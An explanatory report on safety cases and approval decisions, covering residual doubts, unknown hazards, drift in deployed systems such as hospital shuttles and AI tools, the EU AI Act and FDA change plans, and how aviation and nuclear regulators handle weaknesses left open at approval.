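Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for the figures assessors must enter, and few instructions for using the result, such as how to decide whether 80% is enough to put a system into service. They want evidence that different people get similar answers from the same argument, that acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and that systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Until then, they see no justification for basing approval on such a score, though they do not claim that the probability theory behind it is wrong.

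Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound and resolved their objections to it. Reviewers would already have rejected a claim with almost worthless evidence, so stronger claims could not obscure its weakness. The calculation also multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence that the hazard list is complete. If the first is 90%, the result is 89.9% when the second is 99.9%, and 76.5% when the second is 85%.

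This deals well with extreme cases but is less convincing for moderately weak claims. Reviewers might accept a claim they consider 70% likely, and an average over twenty claims would then hide its weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby also discuss how splitting claims can raise the average. In their example, two claims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but replacing the first with ten smaller claims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived because assessors would have less confidence in each smaller piece of evidence. They may be right, but nobody has tested whether assessors behave this way.

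Both sides can point to cases where the other's approach went wrong. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a serious strategic error. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers worried about how rubber seals would behave in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that allowed too little for unknowns. Bloomfield and Rushby mention both cases and keep logical soundness and critical challenge as their main tests. In slides for NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield writes that the role of the numbers is to "explore assessments and tradeoffs, not deliver verdict".

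Numbers are much safer for ranking doubts than for passing or failing a system. In the seven-day example, raising confidence in detection from 0.48 to 0.9 would lift the product from 0.22 to 0.41, while raising confidence in the update from 0.81 to 0.95 would lift it only to 0.26. The developer should therefore work on detection before the update, even if each figure is wrong by 0.1. Errors of that size could reverse the order of detection and removal, so the developer can't rely on the ranking to choose between those two.

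A model can help in the same way when its figures are guesses. Bloomfield and Rushby modelled a testing process using probabilities they admit they "plucked from the air". In the model, a faulty program passed its tests 33% of the time, largely because the standard for judging the results was poor. Requiring a specification that was easy to test against cut this to 13%. A team that built such a model would know to examine how it judges its tests, even though neither percentage describes a real project. Barrett and colleagues similarly found, in their own attempt, that credible figures were hard to obtain but that estimating them can improve the safety case.

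A rule such as "approve at 95%" would lose this benefit. Teams would have a reason to choose whichever formula gives the highest score, and decision-makers would see the score without the assumptions behind it.

### Accepting a residual doubt

A doubt the team cannot remove becomes a residual doubt only when somebody has assessed its risk and accepted it. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely reviewers are to be wrong in letting the doubt stand, and what the worst consequences would be. If the risk from a single doubt is above the project's threshold, the doubt is "significant" and the team has to eliminate or mitigate it. A "minor" doubt is below the threshold alone but may exceed it together with others. Minor doubts can stay if their number and combined severity are "manageable". For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code checker might be acceptable when a hundred would not be. "Negligible"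 doubts are harmless even in large numbers.

These classes help only if the project can estimate the risk, and Barrett and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 does not appear to explain how. For a doubt that people can describe, a rough calculation is often enough. Suppose the medicines chatbot, whose Portuguese tests were inconclusive, will receive 4,000 questions about doses in Portuguese each year. Pharmacists estimate that, at worst, 1 answer in 100 will have an unclear warning and 1 in 50 people who read such an answer will take a harmful dose. That is up to 0.8 harmful doses a year, and the company should not accept this risk because some of those doses could kill.

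The company could instead show a table of maximum doses, written by pharmacists, next to every Portuguese answer. If the pharmacists then expect an unclear warning to mislead only 1 reader in 5,000, the estimate falls to one harmful dose in about 125 years. The company would be just as unsure about the chatbot's wording, but an unclear warning would be much less likely to lead to a harmful dose. It would still have to check that the table works, because 1 in 5,000 is also an estimate.

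Even a modest doubt can contribute most of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for this:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is right, and R₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the signal supplier is 95% confident that its controller fails dangerously once in 100,000 years. If the argument is wrong, the rate could be once in 100 years. The overall rate is then about once in 2,000 years, or 50 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. Halving the claimed rate would barely change the overall rate. The supplier would do better to investigate the doubt or limit the consequences if the argument is wrong.

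As with a deferred test, one named person should be responsible for accepting the doubt. For the chatbot, this could be the company's head of patient safety, who needs the power to switch off the Portuguese service. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch is a poor choice. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that acceptance must be a conscious judgement recorded in the safety case. If the project uses defeater cards, the card for this doubt should also list the tests that failed to settle it, estimate its likelihood and explain why it is not worth reducing further.

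Acceptance also needs a scheduled review. The head of patient safety might set it for after six months or 2,000 Portuguese dosing questions, whichever comes first, and bring it forward if anyone reports a wrong dose. By then the company will have real questions to compare with its test questions, and pharmacists can check the estimate of 1 in 100. If nobody carries out the review, the acceptance should lapse and the chatbot should go back to English.

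### Hazards nobody can describe

This procedure fails when nobody can say what the hazard is. Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem with new types of cyberattack. Developers cannot test whether a model could help with an attack that no one has imagined, so the safety case relies on detecting such attacks after release. But monitoring may take longer than a day to detect something unfamiliar. Accepting this residual doubt requires an estimate of how likely an undetected attack is and how much harm it would do, and nobody can make a convincing estimate without knowing what the attack is. The researchers expect this to be a general problem for advanced AI. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience but do not develop the idea.

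Resilience is the ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever the cause. A hospital with offline backups and a practised way of working on paper can survive many kinds of attack, including some that nobody has thought of. Staff can test this in advance, because they can practise restoring records without knowing how an attacker would destroy them. Resilience is therefore the best starting point for an argument about unknown hazards, but it has two serious limits. First, backups can restore lost records but cannot make stolen ones secret again. Second, the AI developer does not control the hospital's backups, so a developer who relies on them is making a claim about thousands of organisations that have never seen its safety case.

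A margin is the distance between normal operation and the point where harm begins. The developer in the example could aim to take the model offline in two days instead of seven, which would leave spare time in case something went wrong. A margin protects against an unforeseen problem only if the problem uses up the quantity that has the margin. Extra time helps against slow detection but not against an attack that does all its damage in an hour. Similarly, testing the railway controller to −40 °C would not have made it any better protected against mice.

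In a staged release, a developer gives the system to a few people first and to more if nothing goes wrong. Unlike a margin, this can reveal an unknown hazard while few people are exposed. However, a first stage without incidents is only limited evidence of safety. If 1,000 people use a system for a month without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 incidents per 1,000 users a month under the rule for clean trials, assuming that the users are independent and typical. Early users may be better behaved than later ones, and an attacker with a new method has good reason to wait for the full release. Staging also depends on being able to withdraw the system, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

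Refusing to approve a system avoids the hazard but also gives up whatever good the system would have done. Refusal is hard to defend as a general response to unknown hazards, because any new system might have them. The case for refusal is strong when the worst outcome would be very severe, nobody can show a limit to the harm, and nobody could stop the system in time.

People can often judge what a system could damage without knowing how the damage would happen. A model that answers questions for 200 vetted security companies, with no access to other computers and a tested off switch, has fewer ways to cause a disaster than the same model connected to the control software of a power grid. Assessors can examine its access, its users and the time it takes to switch off. A severity estimate based on these limits gives a named person a defined risk to accept, but it depends on the limits holding,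 and a security company could still misuse an answer after the model is offline.

For the vetted companies, a staged release with rehearsed recovery could be reasonable if the developer can also justify the risk from answers it cannot take back. But the developer should refuse to connect the model to the power grid if a day without power could kill people and the best argument that a new attack would be caught within a week warrants a confidence of about 0.2.

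## When the system has drifted from what was approved

Suppose a hospital runs self-driving shuttles between its buildings. Their safety case was sound when the transport authority approved it. A year later, lorries from a new building site spread mud over the lane markings that the shuttles steer by. The safety case's argument still holds for clean roads, but it doesn't cover the conditions the shuttles now drive in.

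Nobody can find the mud by reading the safety case, so someone has to compare the case with the shuttles, the road and the staff as they are now.

### Five kinds of drift

Drift can begin in the system, its use, its environment, the way staff work with it, or the knowledge behind the evidence.

| Kind | Example | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| System | A software update changes how the shuttles recognise pedestrians | The engineer who keeps the version record |
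| Use | The shuttles start taking children to a new nursery | The timetable planner |
| Environment | Mud covers the lane markings | The estates manager |
| Practice | Attendants skip the morning camera cleaning when the service is late | A supervisor who watches a shift |
| Knowledge | A better simulator shows that the old one overestimated grip on wet roads | A test engineer, perhaps at another company |

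Most of these people will never have read the safety case. The estates manager who agrees a route for the lorries has no reason to think about lane markings, so the hospital has to tell each person which changes to report and to whom.

Use and practice are easy to confuse. Use means the jobs the hospital gives the shuttles, and practice means how staff carry out the tasks the safety case relies on. A change of use usually starts with a decision that somebody can look up and reverse, but practice can change without one, for example when each attendant skips the cleaning only on busy mornings.

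Drift in knowledge is unusual because nothing on the road has changed. If the old simulator gave a stopping distance of 9 metres in the wet and the better one gives 12, the shuttles needed 12 metres all along. The hospital can't restore confidence in the old simulator by washing the road or retraining its attendants, so the manufacturer has to change the shuttle or revise the claim. It also has to recheck every other claim that relied on the same simulator, which is much quicker if the safety case records the test method behind each result. AI developers face the same problem when somebody publishes a new way to make a model ignore its restrictions, even if their earlier tests were accurate for the methods known at the time.

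### Drift without visible harm

Small changes in practice can add up while everything appears to be going well. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) calls this "practical drift" and distinguishes it from changes in the operating environment, which come from outside the system. Staff relax a safeguard to save time, and when nothing bad happens they relax another, without meaning to undermine safety. Claims about those safeguards are then false, but the lack of accidents hides the increased risk.

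Denney and Pai propose "dynamic assurance", which they define as continued, justified confidence that a system is operating at a level of risk consistent with an approved baseline. Some other researchers use the term for systems that trade safety against performance while they run. Denney and Pai warn that such trade-offs can start practical drift.

The paper's example is an aircraft that taxis by itself. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensors, and a controller keeps it near the centreline of the runway. The accident to avoid is running off the side. One of five safeguards disengages the network when the aircraft strays too far. That safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.75.

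To get more traffic through, the operators then let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts. In the next 10 taxi operations, it fails to meet its original requirement 4 times. Denney and Pai combine the old and new results:

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 0.714

They also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured, from 0.05 to 0.067. With both changes, the probability of running off the side rises from 1 in 62,500 operations to about 1 in 42,000. The new probability is 1.49 times the baseline, a figure they call the "risk ratio". But the risk stays in the same category of the aviation risk matrix, so a manager who saw only the category would not see the increase.

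Next, the operators accept larger deviations from the centreline and delay the emergency braking. The probability of an aircraft leaving the runway rises to about 1 in 4,200, which is 15 times the baseline and breaches the safety target. Even at that rate, an airport would have a 79% chance of completing 1,000 such operations without this happening. Denney and Pai suggest plotting the risk ratio over time, because a rising line can show drift before there is an accident.

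The figures are illustrative, and the first step is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. A safeguard whose reliability was still 0.75 would have about a 22% chance of failing at least 4 times in 10 operations. The example also counts the other six operations as successes for the safeguard, while assuming that the markings were obscured only four times. If the safeguard was needed only on those four occasions, it failed every time, and its estimated reliability should fall to 0.667. The method also covers only one scenario at a time and does not yet deal with replacing a safeguard, and the prototype uses single estimates without carrying their uncertainty through the calculation.

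### Where operation supports the argument

To monitor for drift, a team first has to know which parts of the argument depend on what happens after approval. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) propose marking each of these parts with an "operational claim point". It works like the assurance claim points that reviewers use to search for weaknesses, but it links to a separate argument about operation.

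The claim that an insulin pump is safe for routine use gets one of these points because it holds only while people use the pump as the designers expected. In hospitals, the supporting evidence is the insulin procedures and audits of whether staff follow them. At home, it is training and follow-up, every three months for children and newly diagnosed patients and every twelve months for established patients. The list of hazards also gets a point because somebody has to identify new hazards that appear in operation.

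On airliners, emergency chutes deploy when someone opens a door, unless the crew has first switched the door to manual. The design therefore relies on the crew doing a routine task on every flight. Fenn and colleagues support this reliance with crew training, rehearsals and a check by a second person. They give maintenance of the chutes its own claim point.

Acfield and Weaver, whom Fenn and colleagues discuss, concluded that safety cases are the wrong tool for decisions in operation, and they prefer diagrams that show the barriers between a hazard and an accident. These diagrams are certainly easier to use on a busy shift, but Fenn and colleagues reply that operators who rely on them don't understand how each barrier contributes to safety. This matters most when somebody wants to relax a barrier. An attendant who knows only that the cameras need cleaning by 7 a.m. may see late cleaning as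 a minor lapse, but might hold the shuttle back if they knew that pedestrian detection depends on clean cameras. Fenn and colleagues have not yet evaluated their method with designers or operators.

### Giving a claim a measurement and an owner

The US standard UL 4600 (UL, 2023) applies this idea to self-driving vehicles. It covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for them, and it requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes these indicators as a way to detect safeguards that turn out not to work. In that paper, an indicator pairs a metric, backed by evidence, with a threshold, and a claim in the safety case depends on how the two compare.

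Safety performance indicators must be linked to a claim in the safety case, so many figures that companies already collect do not qualify. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of how smoothly a vehicle corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes. Indicators can be lagging, such as the number of collisions, or leading, such as how often a single sensor channel fails to detect a pedestrian. Leading indicators can warn of a problem before anyone is hurt, but only if the team has good reason to think they predict harm.

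One claim about the shuttles is that they make needless emergency stops, which could throw a standing passenger to the floor, at most once per 1,000 hours. The hospital can monitor this claim in four steps.

1. Choose the measurement. An engineer watches the video of every emergency stop and counts those with no obstacle in the way.
2. Set a threshold before collecting any data.
3. Name the person who must act on a breach and give them the power to do so. Here it is the hospital's transport manager, who can restrict or suspend the service.
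4. Decide in advance what a breach does to the claim.

The definition of the measurement has to stay fixed. Denney and Pai insist on this in the taxiing example, where the metric still counts failures against the original requirement after the operators relax it. If the metric had changed along with the requirement, it would have missed some or all of the four violations.

Whoever sets a threshold should not be someone who could be embarrassed if the system crosses it. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs* divides the monitoring of automated vehicles in service among four parties. The operator collects the data, and the manufacturer calculates the indicators. The regulator and the approval authority are responsible for targets and thresholds, which they set after consulting the manufacturer, and for any new requirements that follow.

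A breach should immediately make the claim unsupported, along with higher claims such as "standing passengers are safe". The original claim becomes false only if an investigation shows that the true rate is above 1 in 1,000 hours. In the meantime, the transport manager could restrict the shuttles to seated passengers.

Some claims need a comparison instead of a count. The hospital can check every night that each shuttle runs the approved software version, with a threshold of one mismatch. To track changes in knowledge, it can ask the manufacturer to confirm every six months that nobody has discredited the test methods.

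### Setting one alarm

The ten shuttles together drive 2,000 hours a month, so at the approved rate the hospital should expect two needless stops. Three in a month is no cause for alarm, since chance alone would produce three or more in about a third of months. If stops occur independently and at a constant rate, the probability of exactly k stops in a month is:

P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ / k!

Five or more stops would occur by chance in about 5% of months, and six or more in about 1.7%. The table compares these two thresholds with a slower alarm that goes off at 16 stops in 10,000 hours.

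| True rate per 1,000 hours | 5 or more in 2,000 hours | 6 or more in 2,000 hours | 16 or more in 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as approved) | 5% | 1.7% | 5% |
| 2 | 37% | 21% | 84% |
| 3 | 71% | 55% | over 99% |
| 5 | 97% | 93% | over 99% |

The first row gives the chance of a false alarm, and the others give the chance of catching a real increase. Over a year of monthly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 48% with a threshold of five and 18% with a threshold of six. But if the true rate has doubled, the alarm takes an average of 2.7 months with a threshold of five and 4.7 months with a threshold of six. Passengers would go through about eight more needless stops before the alarm with a threshold of six.

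The right threshold depends on what the alarm triggers. Reviewing the videos again takes an engineer an afternoon, so a false alarm every year or two is acceptable, but banning standing passengers inconveniences hundreds of people. The hospital could therefore investigate at five stops and restrict the service at six. It could also run the slower alarm, because five months of data usually reveal a doubled rate that a monthly count will often miss.

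False alarms become more frequent as a team adds indicators. With 20 indicators, each with a 5% monthly chance of a false alarm, the transport manager should expect an average of one a month even if nothing has drifted, and may soon stop taking them seriously. The threshold in the taxiing example is much more likely to cause a false alarm. Denney and Pai allow the safeguard at most 2 failures in 10 operations, deliberately requiring better performance than it showed in flight tests. If it performed exactly as it did in those tests, it would breach that limit about 47% of the time.

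The calculation fails if the stops share a cause. Five stops in one afternoon beside the same overhanging bush do not show that the general rate has risen, though the bush still needs cutting back. An unusually quiet period also deserves attention. At the approved rate, about one in 400 three-month periods would pass without a needless stop by chance. The shuttles may have improved, or the software that flags emergency stops for review may have broken.

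Waiting to count rare and severe events would be reckless. If the safety case claims one serious collision per million hours, this fleet would have one about every 42 years on average. The service should stop after a single such collision until somebody understands why it happened, and day-to-day monitoring has to rely on leading indicators such as missed pedestrians.

### When EU law requires a new assessment

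Once someone finds drift, the law may require more than a revised safety case. Under the EU's AI Act, that depends on whether the system has undergone a "substantial modification". Article 3(23), in the amended text of July 2026 that Osborne Clarke reproduces, defines this as a change to an AI system, after it goes on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which establishes whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or modify the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

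Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system that undergoes a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the current deployer keeps using it. For systems that continue to learn in service, changes to the system and its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation.

For most of the sensitive uses in Annex III, including recruitment, the provider carries out any new assessment itself, so it may not involve an outside reviewer. Anyone relying on the result should ask who did the assessment.

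CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) considers a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department then uses the tool to decide on internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds analysis of video recordings. If the initial assessment did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider of the modified system, with a provider's duties. CERRE is a European research centre, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes this paper.

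Other changes are harder to classify. The department might lower the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's own settings, or retrain the tool on the past year's applications, which could shift its accuracy for some groups. The vendor might replace the general-purpose model inside the tool. The classification depends partly on how broad the provider made its initial assessment, which CERRE points out is a strategic choice. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject.

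CERRE takes a rule of thumb from the Commission's guide to EU product rules. A change is substantial if new protective measures are needed and the change takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. The provider does not have to repeat tests of anything the change has not affected. The rule is much harder to apply to general-purpose AI, because such systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare against.

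The legal test also covers less than a safety case has to, because it requires a change to the AI system itself. If applicants start writing their CVs with AI, the recruitment tool receives material unlike anything in its tests, but nobody has modified the tool. The tool is also unchanged when recruiters stop reading the applications it rejects, or when a better test reveals a bias that was there from the start. Any of these could undermine the safety case without requiring a new conformity assessment.

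Other parts of the Act partly fill this gap. Providers' post-market monitoring is meant to identify any need for corrective action. If an outside assessor, known as a notified body, finds that a system it certified no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in the products covered by Annex I. A recruitment tool that its provider assessed internally has no such certificate, so drift in its environment may go unnoticed unless the provider or the employer measures it.

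### Changes approved in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI seek approval for future changes along with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain the modifications the maker intends to make, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the marketing submission, and the maker can then make the modifications it describes without a new submission for each one.

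Suppose a device checks brain scans for bleeding. Its plan might let the maker retrain it every year on scans from the same types of scanner, and release the new version only if it misses no more bleeds than the old one on 2,000 scans kept back for testing. A new version that passed would still match the approval. Extending the device to a new type of scanner would fall outside the plan, as would releasing a version that failed the test.

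The exception in Article 43(4) similarly benefits providers who plan changes in advance, although it covers only systems that continue to learn. Either arrangement invites abuse by providers who describe future changes so loosely that almost anything fits. A plan that promises only "periodic improvements to accuracy", for example, gives a reviewer nothing to check. A usable plan states what may change, by how much, which test the new version must pass, and what happens if it fails.

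Even a good change plan covers only one system. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive its ward alarms should be after surgery. The supplier of the first system retrains it on more recent patients, as its change plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people, but its risk scores now mean something slightly different. The ward system may then receive scores outside the range its makers validated, and its warnings may get worse although nobody has changed it.

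Neither supplier has necessarily made a substantial modification, and CERRE leaves open how to divide responsibility in such a case. Only the hospital can see both systems at work, so it needs a safety case for the combination, with an indicator such as the share of deteriorating patients whom the ward system flags in time. It should also ask the first supplier for its change plan and for notice before each update. With enough notice, it can test the new scores in the ward system on old patient records before any patient depends on them.

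## Deciding on approval while weaknesses remain open

Whoever approves a system usually has to decide before the team has resolved every weakness, even though some of those still open could kill people. Aviation and nuclear regulators have written rules for deciding which weaknesses can stay open.

### Open problems on an aircraft

*AMC 20-189 The Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2020), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), covers problems in aircraft electronics and software that are still open at approval. EASA developed the technical content with the US Federal Aviation Administration, which published its own version as *Management of Open Problem Reports (OPRs)* (2022). The guidance applies to systems that could cause or contribute to a Major, Hazardous or Catastrophic failure, the top three of aviation's five severity levels. It is not mandatory, but a manufacturer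 that uses another method must show EASA that the method is equally safe.

A problem report can record unexpected behaviour, a departure from the planned development process, or a fault in the project's documents and data. The report stays open until a formal review confirms that the solution works, so a problem that engineers have corrected and tested may still be open at approval. Each open problem goes into one of four classes. The examples in the table are invented.

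| Class | What belongs in it | Example | What the manufacturer must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Problems that could lead to a Major or worse failure, or affect compliance with operating rules | The altitude display sometimes freezes for ten seconds | Why the safety effect is acceptable, and any limits on functions or operation |
| Functional | Other problems that affect what the system does | A maintenance screen shows the wrong date | What keeps the safety effect Minor or absent, and any limits |
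| Process | Departures from the process that cannot affect safety or function | A manager signed a completed checklist a week late | How far the departure went, and why it can have no such effect |
| Life-cycle data | Faults in documents or data that did not come from a process failure | A design document misspells the name of a part | Why the fault cannot affect safety or function |

For every problem, the manufacturer also identifies the affected part or process, describes the problem in terms the reader can understand, states the conditions in which it occurs, and lists any known links to other open problems.

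If several classes fit, the highest in the table applies. For example, the manufacturer can file a missing requirement as a document fault, under "Life-cycle data", only after ruling out the other three classes.

A "Significant" problem should be resolved before approval unless mitigation or justification makes its safety effect acceptable. The frozen altitude display might be acceptable if the crew has a second display that runs on different software and a warning when the two disagree. Without these safeguards, the manufacturer should correct the fault before approval.

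When classifying a problem, suppliers can count mitigations they control, but they can count another party's mitigations only after checking them with that party. For example, an engine maker may regard a partial loss of thrust as minor for the engine, but it could be far more serious for the aircraft. Unless the engine maker can confirm that the effect on the aircraft is no worse than Minor, it should classify the problem as "Significant".

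EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2018-09* (2020), which records the consultation on the draft, includes an objection from Rolls-Royce to letting mitigations lower a problem's class. The company warned that a problem could depend on a hardware feature that engineers later change without reassessing the problem. It wanted mitigations to justify leaving a problem open, but not lowering its class. EASA replied that most problems would then be classed as "Significant", which would make the essential ones harder to see. A project can meet both concerns by recording two classes for each problem, one without mitigations and one with them, so that readers can see which class applies if a mitigation is later lost.

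### Why missing verification takes a higher class

Suppose an autopilot must disconnect within half a second when the pilot pulls hard on the controls. The test plan has ten cases, but the rig breaks after nine and the team never runs the tenth. All nine results are good. The team could file this under "Process" as a departure from the test plan, and it would attract little attention there.

EASA reserves the "Process" class for problems that cannot affect safety or function, so a requirement that the team has not fully verified because of a process failure should not go there. Because nobody knows what the tenth case would have shown, the problem belongs under "Significant" or "Functional". Here it would be "Significant", since a slow disconnection could cause a serious accident.

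Under the four working categories, the missing tenth case is an evidence gap. EASA grades the gap by the harm that the missing result might reveal. Grading it by its cause, such as a broken test rig, would make it look like a minor administrative problem. A failed tenth case would certainly have been "Significant", so an untested one should not get a milder label, because then a team could gain by not testing. The same reasoning applies outside aviation.

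The General Aviation Manufacturers Association pointed out that EASA's definitions did not clearly cover faults in test procedures, and that the example appeared only in the guidance. It asked EASA to clarify the main text. EASA declined, saying that the word "potential" in the definitions already covers such cases. A company writing its own rules would do better to include the example, because a busy engineer can easily read "potential effect" as "an effect we have some reason to expect".

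### How the nuclear regulator carries matters forward

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, can assess a reactor design before anyone has chosen to build it at a particular site. The process is voluntary and does not result in a licence. ONR's *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) describes a three-step assessment that takes about four years, and a graded set of questions for the designer.

| Question | When ONR raises it | What the designer must do |
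|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Query | ONR needs clarification or more information, and there may be nothing wrong | Answer it |
| Regulatory Observation | There may be a shortfall | Do new work under a resolution plan |
| Regulatory Issue | There is a serious shortfall that could prevent acceptance | Do new work under a resolution plan |

A query can become an observation or an issue if the designer doesn't answer it satisfactorily. ONR can also raise a shortfall directly as an observation or an issue. The grade depends on how serious the shortfall is, whatever its cause.

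At the end of a full assessment, ONR can accept the design, refuse to accept it, or give an interim acceptance. An interim acceptance lists "GDA Issues" (from "Generic Design Assessment"), which are significant but resolvable. ONR will consider giving one only if the designer has a credible plan and timetable for resolving each issue, and all the issues must be resolved before ONR will consider allowing safety-related construction to start.

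Less serious matters can go forward as "assessment findings", which a future site licensee has to resolve. ONR generally uses this label only if the case for the design is already sufficient and there is a good reason for further evidence to come later. It lists six such reasons. Resolving the matter may need information about the site, depend on the licensee's design choices or its organisation, or involve features specific to the operator. It may also require a plant that is already being built or commissioned, or more design detail than anyone could reasonably expect at this stage. Lack of time or money is not on the list, so a designer can't use either to justify leaving a test for the licensee.

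The UK HPR1000, a pressurised water reactor based on a Chinese design, entered its final assessment step with weaknesses still open. It was assessed under an earlier version of the guidance, which had four steps. When the third ended, World Nuclear News' *UK HPR1000 moves to final design assessment stage* quoted ONR's head of regulation for the design, who had found nothing fundamental that would prevent acceptance. ONR had raised observations on several areas that needed more support.

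ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Cross-cutting Topics for the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) covers six topics that affect many parts of the design, such as how the designers trace safety requirements between documents. The inspector recommended acceptance and left six assessment findings for the licensee. According to the summary, these mainly concern site-specific evidence that will become available during detailed design, construction and commissioning. ONR accepted the design in February 2022.

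The summary makes the findings sound milder than they are. Four of the six are requests for the licensee to improve how it traces requirements, and they include specific shortfalls the inspector found during the assessment. In one example, the inspector followed the code for a function of the system that injects cooling water into the reactor in an emergency. The same code covered several functions, and one document wrongly linked it to filtration. The licensee will choose its own process for managing requirements, which is a fair reason to leave part of this work until later, but the designers could have corrected the wrong reference without a site.

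Carrying these findings forward was still reasonable. An operator needs a site licence and then separate permission before it can begin safety-related construction, so nobody is exposed to the reactor while the findings are open. The findings have no due dates, and whoever eventually holds the licence will be responsible for them. For a reactor that nobody has started to build, a construction stage is a better deadline than a calendar date, provided that the regulator can refuse to let the project pass that stage. The same arrangement would be a poor one for a system already in use.

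### Should the category affect the decision?

Does a project need the four working categories, or should it list its weaknesses by severity and deal with the worst first?

Handling the categories separately is practical because each leads to different work, by different people, on a different timetable. A maintenance department has to look after the signal controller's heaters for as long as the restriction lasts, while the controller's cold tests need a climate chamber and a scheduled date. Drift may already be putting people at risk, so a three-month deadline could be sensible for a test that nothing depends on yet but reckless for a shuttle that can no longer detect its lane markings.

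A list sorted only by severity doesn't show which weaknesses more testing is likely to resolve. Suppose the two worst entries are equally severe. One is an emergency stop that nobody has tested, and the other is a doubt that three rounds of tests have failed to settle. Another week of testing might resolve the first but not the second, so a manager who split the test budget equally between them could waste half of it.

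One argument against letting a weakness's category affect approval is that the category doesn't change the harm. A pedestrian hit by a shuttle is equally hurt whether the cause was an evidence gap or drift. If the category can tip the decision, a system may be approved despite a dangerous weakness because of how that weakness was classified.

Categories also overlap, and even a regulator's definitions need interpretation. One engine maker asked EASA how to classify a missing link between a requirement and the rest of the design documents. EASA answered that it could be "Process" if it came from a shortcoming in the development or verification process, and "Life-cycle data" if it was an isolated slip, provided that it had no effect on safety or function. Two competent engineers could classify the same missing link differently.

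The most serious objection is that developers can choose the mildest label, and the aviation consultation produced evidence of this. The draft included a class called "Other", and the General Aviation Manufacturers Association reported that some organisations had used a similar catch-all for code that broke coding standards, then cited the label as a reason not to take the problems to the aircraft manufacturer for review. Another commenter, T. Reeve, had clients who filed unfinished or untested requirements as "product enhancements". Some had created classes that were not in their plans, which Reeve discovered only by watching them search for every report that was not closed.

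EASA removed "Other" and replied that no class should be hidden and that requirements without full tests need a problem report. It also said that genuine enhancements fall outside the scheme because they are not problem reports. This is logical, but Reeve's clients could still use the exclusion to keep open items out of the scheme. A reviewer should also ask for the list of enhancements and everything else that isn't closed, whatever the developer calls it.

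These objections are convincing reasons not to let a category decide approval, but much weaker reasons not to use categories to plan the work. They also apply partly to severity, since a developer can lower a severity grade by claiming a safeguard that doesn't work. Removing the categories wouldn't prevent that, and it would take away the information about who has to do what.

### A rule that uses both

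Severity and category can be combined, with severity determining whether approval is possible and category determining what would close the weakness. Aviation already uses a similar approach. Its "Significant" and "Functional" classes describe effects, while "Process" and "Life-cycle data" describe kinds of fault, and the kind of fault determines the class only after the manufacturer has ruled out an effect. In a project that uses the four working categories, the rule would have four steps.

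1. Grade each weakness by the worst harm it could credibly contribute to, first without safeguards and then with the safeguards that somebody has checked. If nobody knows the effect, assume the worst credible one.
2. Refuse approval for any use in which a serious weakness remains after safeguards.
3. Use the category to decide what would change that: a working restriction for a limitation, evidence for a gap, an assessed and accepted risk for an uncertainty, and a return to the baseline or a revised safety case for drift.
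4. Look at the remaining weaknesses together before deciding.

The last step matters because several small problems can add up to a large one. In the aviation consultation, manufacturers wanted to leave out problems that are minor alone but serious in combination, because assessing combinations would be a burden, but EASA refused. Brazil's aviation authority, ANAC, was concerned that a large number of open problems may show that a system is immature. EASA agreed but set no maximum, although it may ask a manufacturer for a plan to reduce the number. Manufacturers could easily have got round a fixed maximum by merging several problems into one report.

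Likelihood complicates this rule. Almost any doubt about a railway signal could, in theory, lead to a fatal collision. If the worst imaginable outcome always blocked approval, no railway could ever install a signal, so the grade has to account for how likely the harm is. The team can estimate that likelihood from test results for an unresolved uncertainty, but it usually has no such results for an evidence gap and should assume that the harm could be common. The category therefore still affects the grade, and a developer can still benefit from calling a gap an uncertainty.

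The rule also ignores the harm that refusal can cause. If keeping software out of a hospital would leave patients with a slower service, the decision-maker should write that down. This harm is a good reason to look for a narrower use that could be approved now, though it doesn't make a serious weakness acceptable.

### A register of five weaknesses

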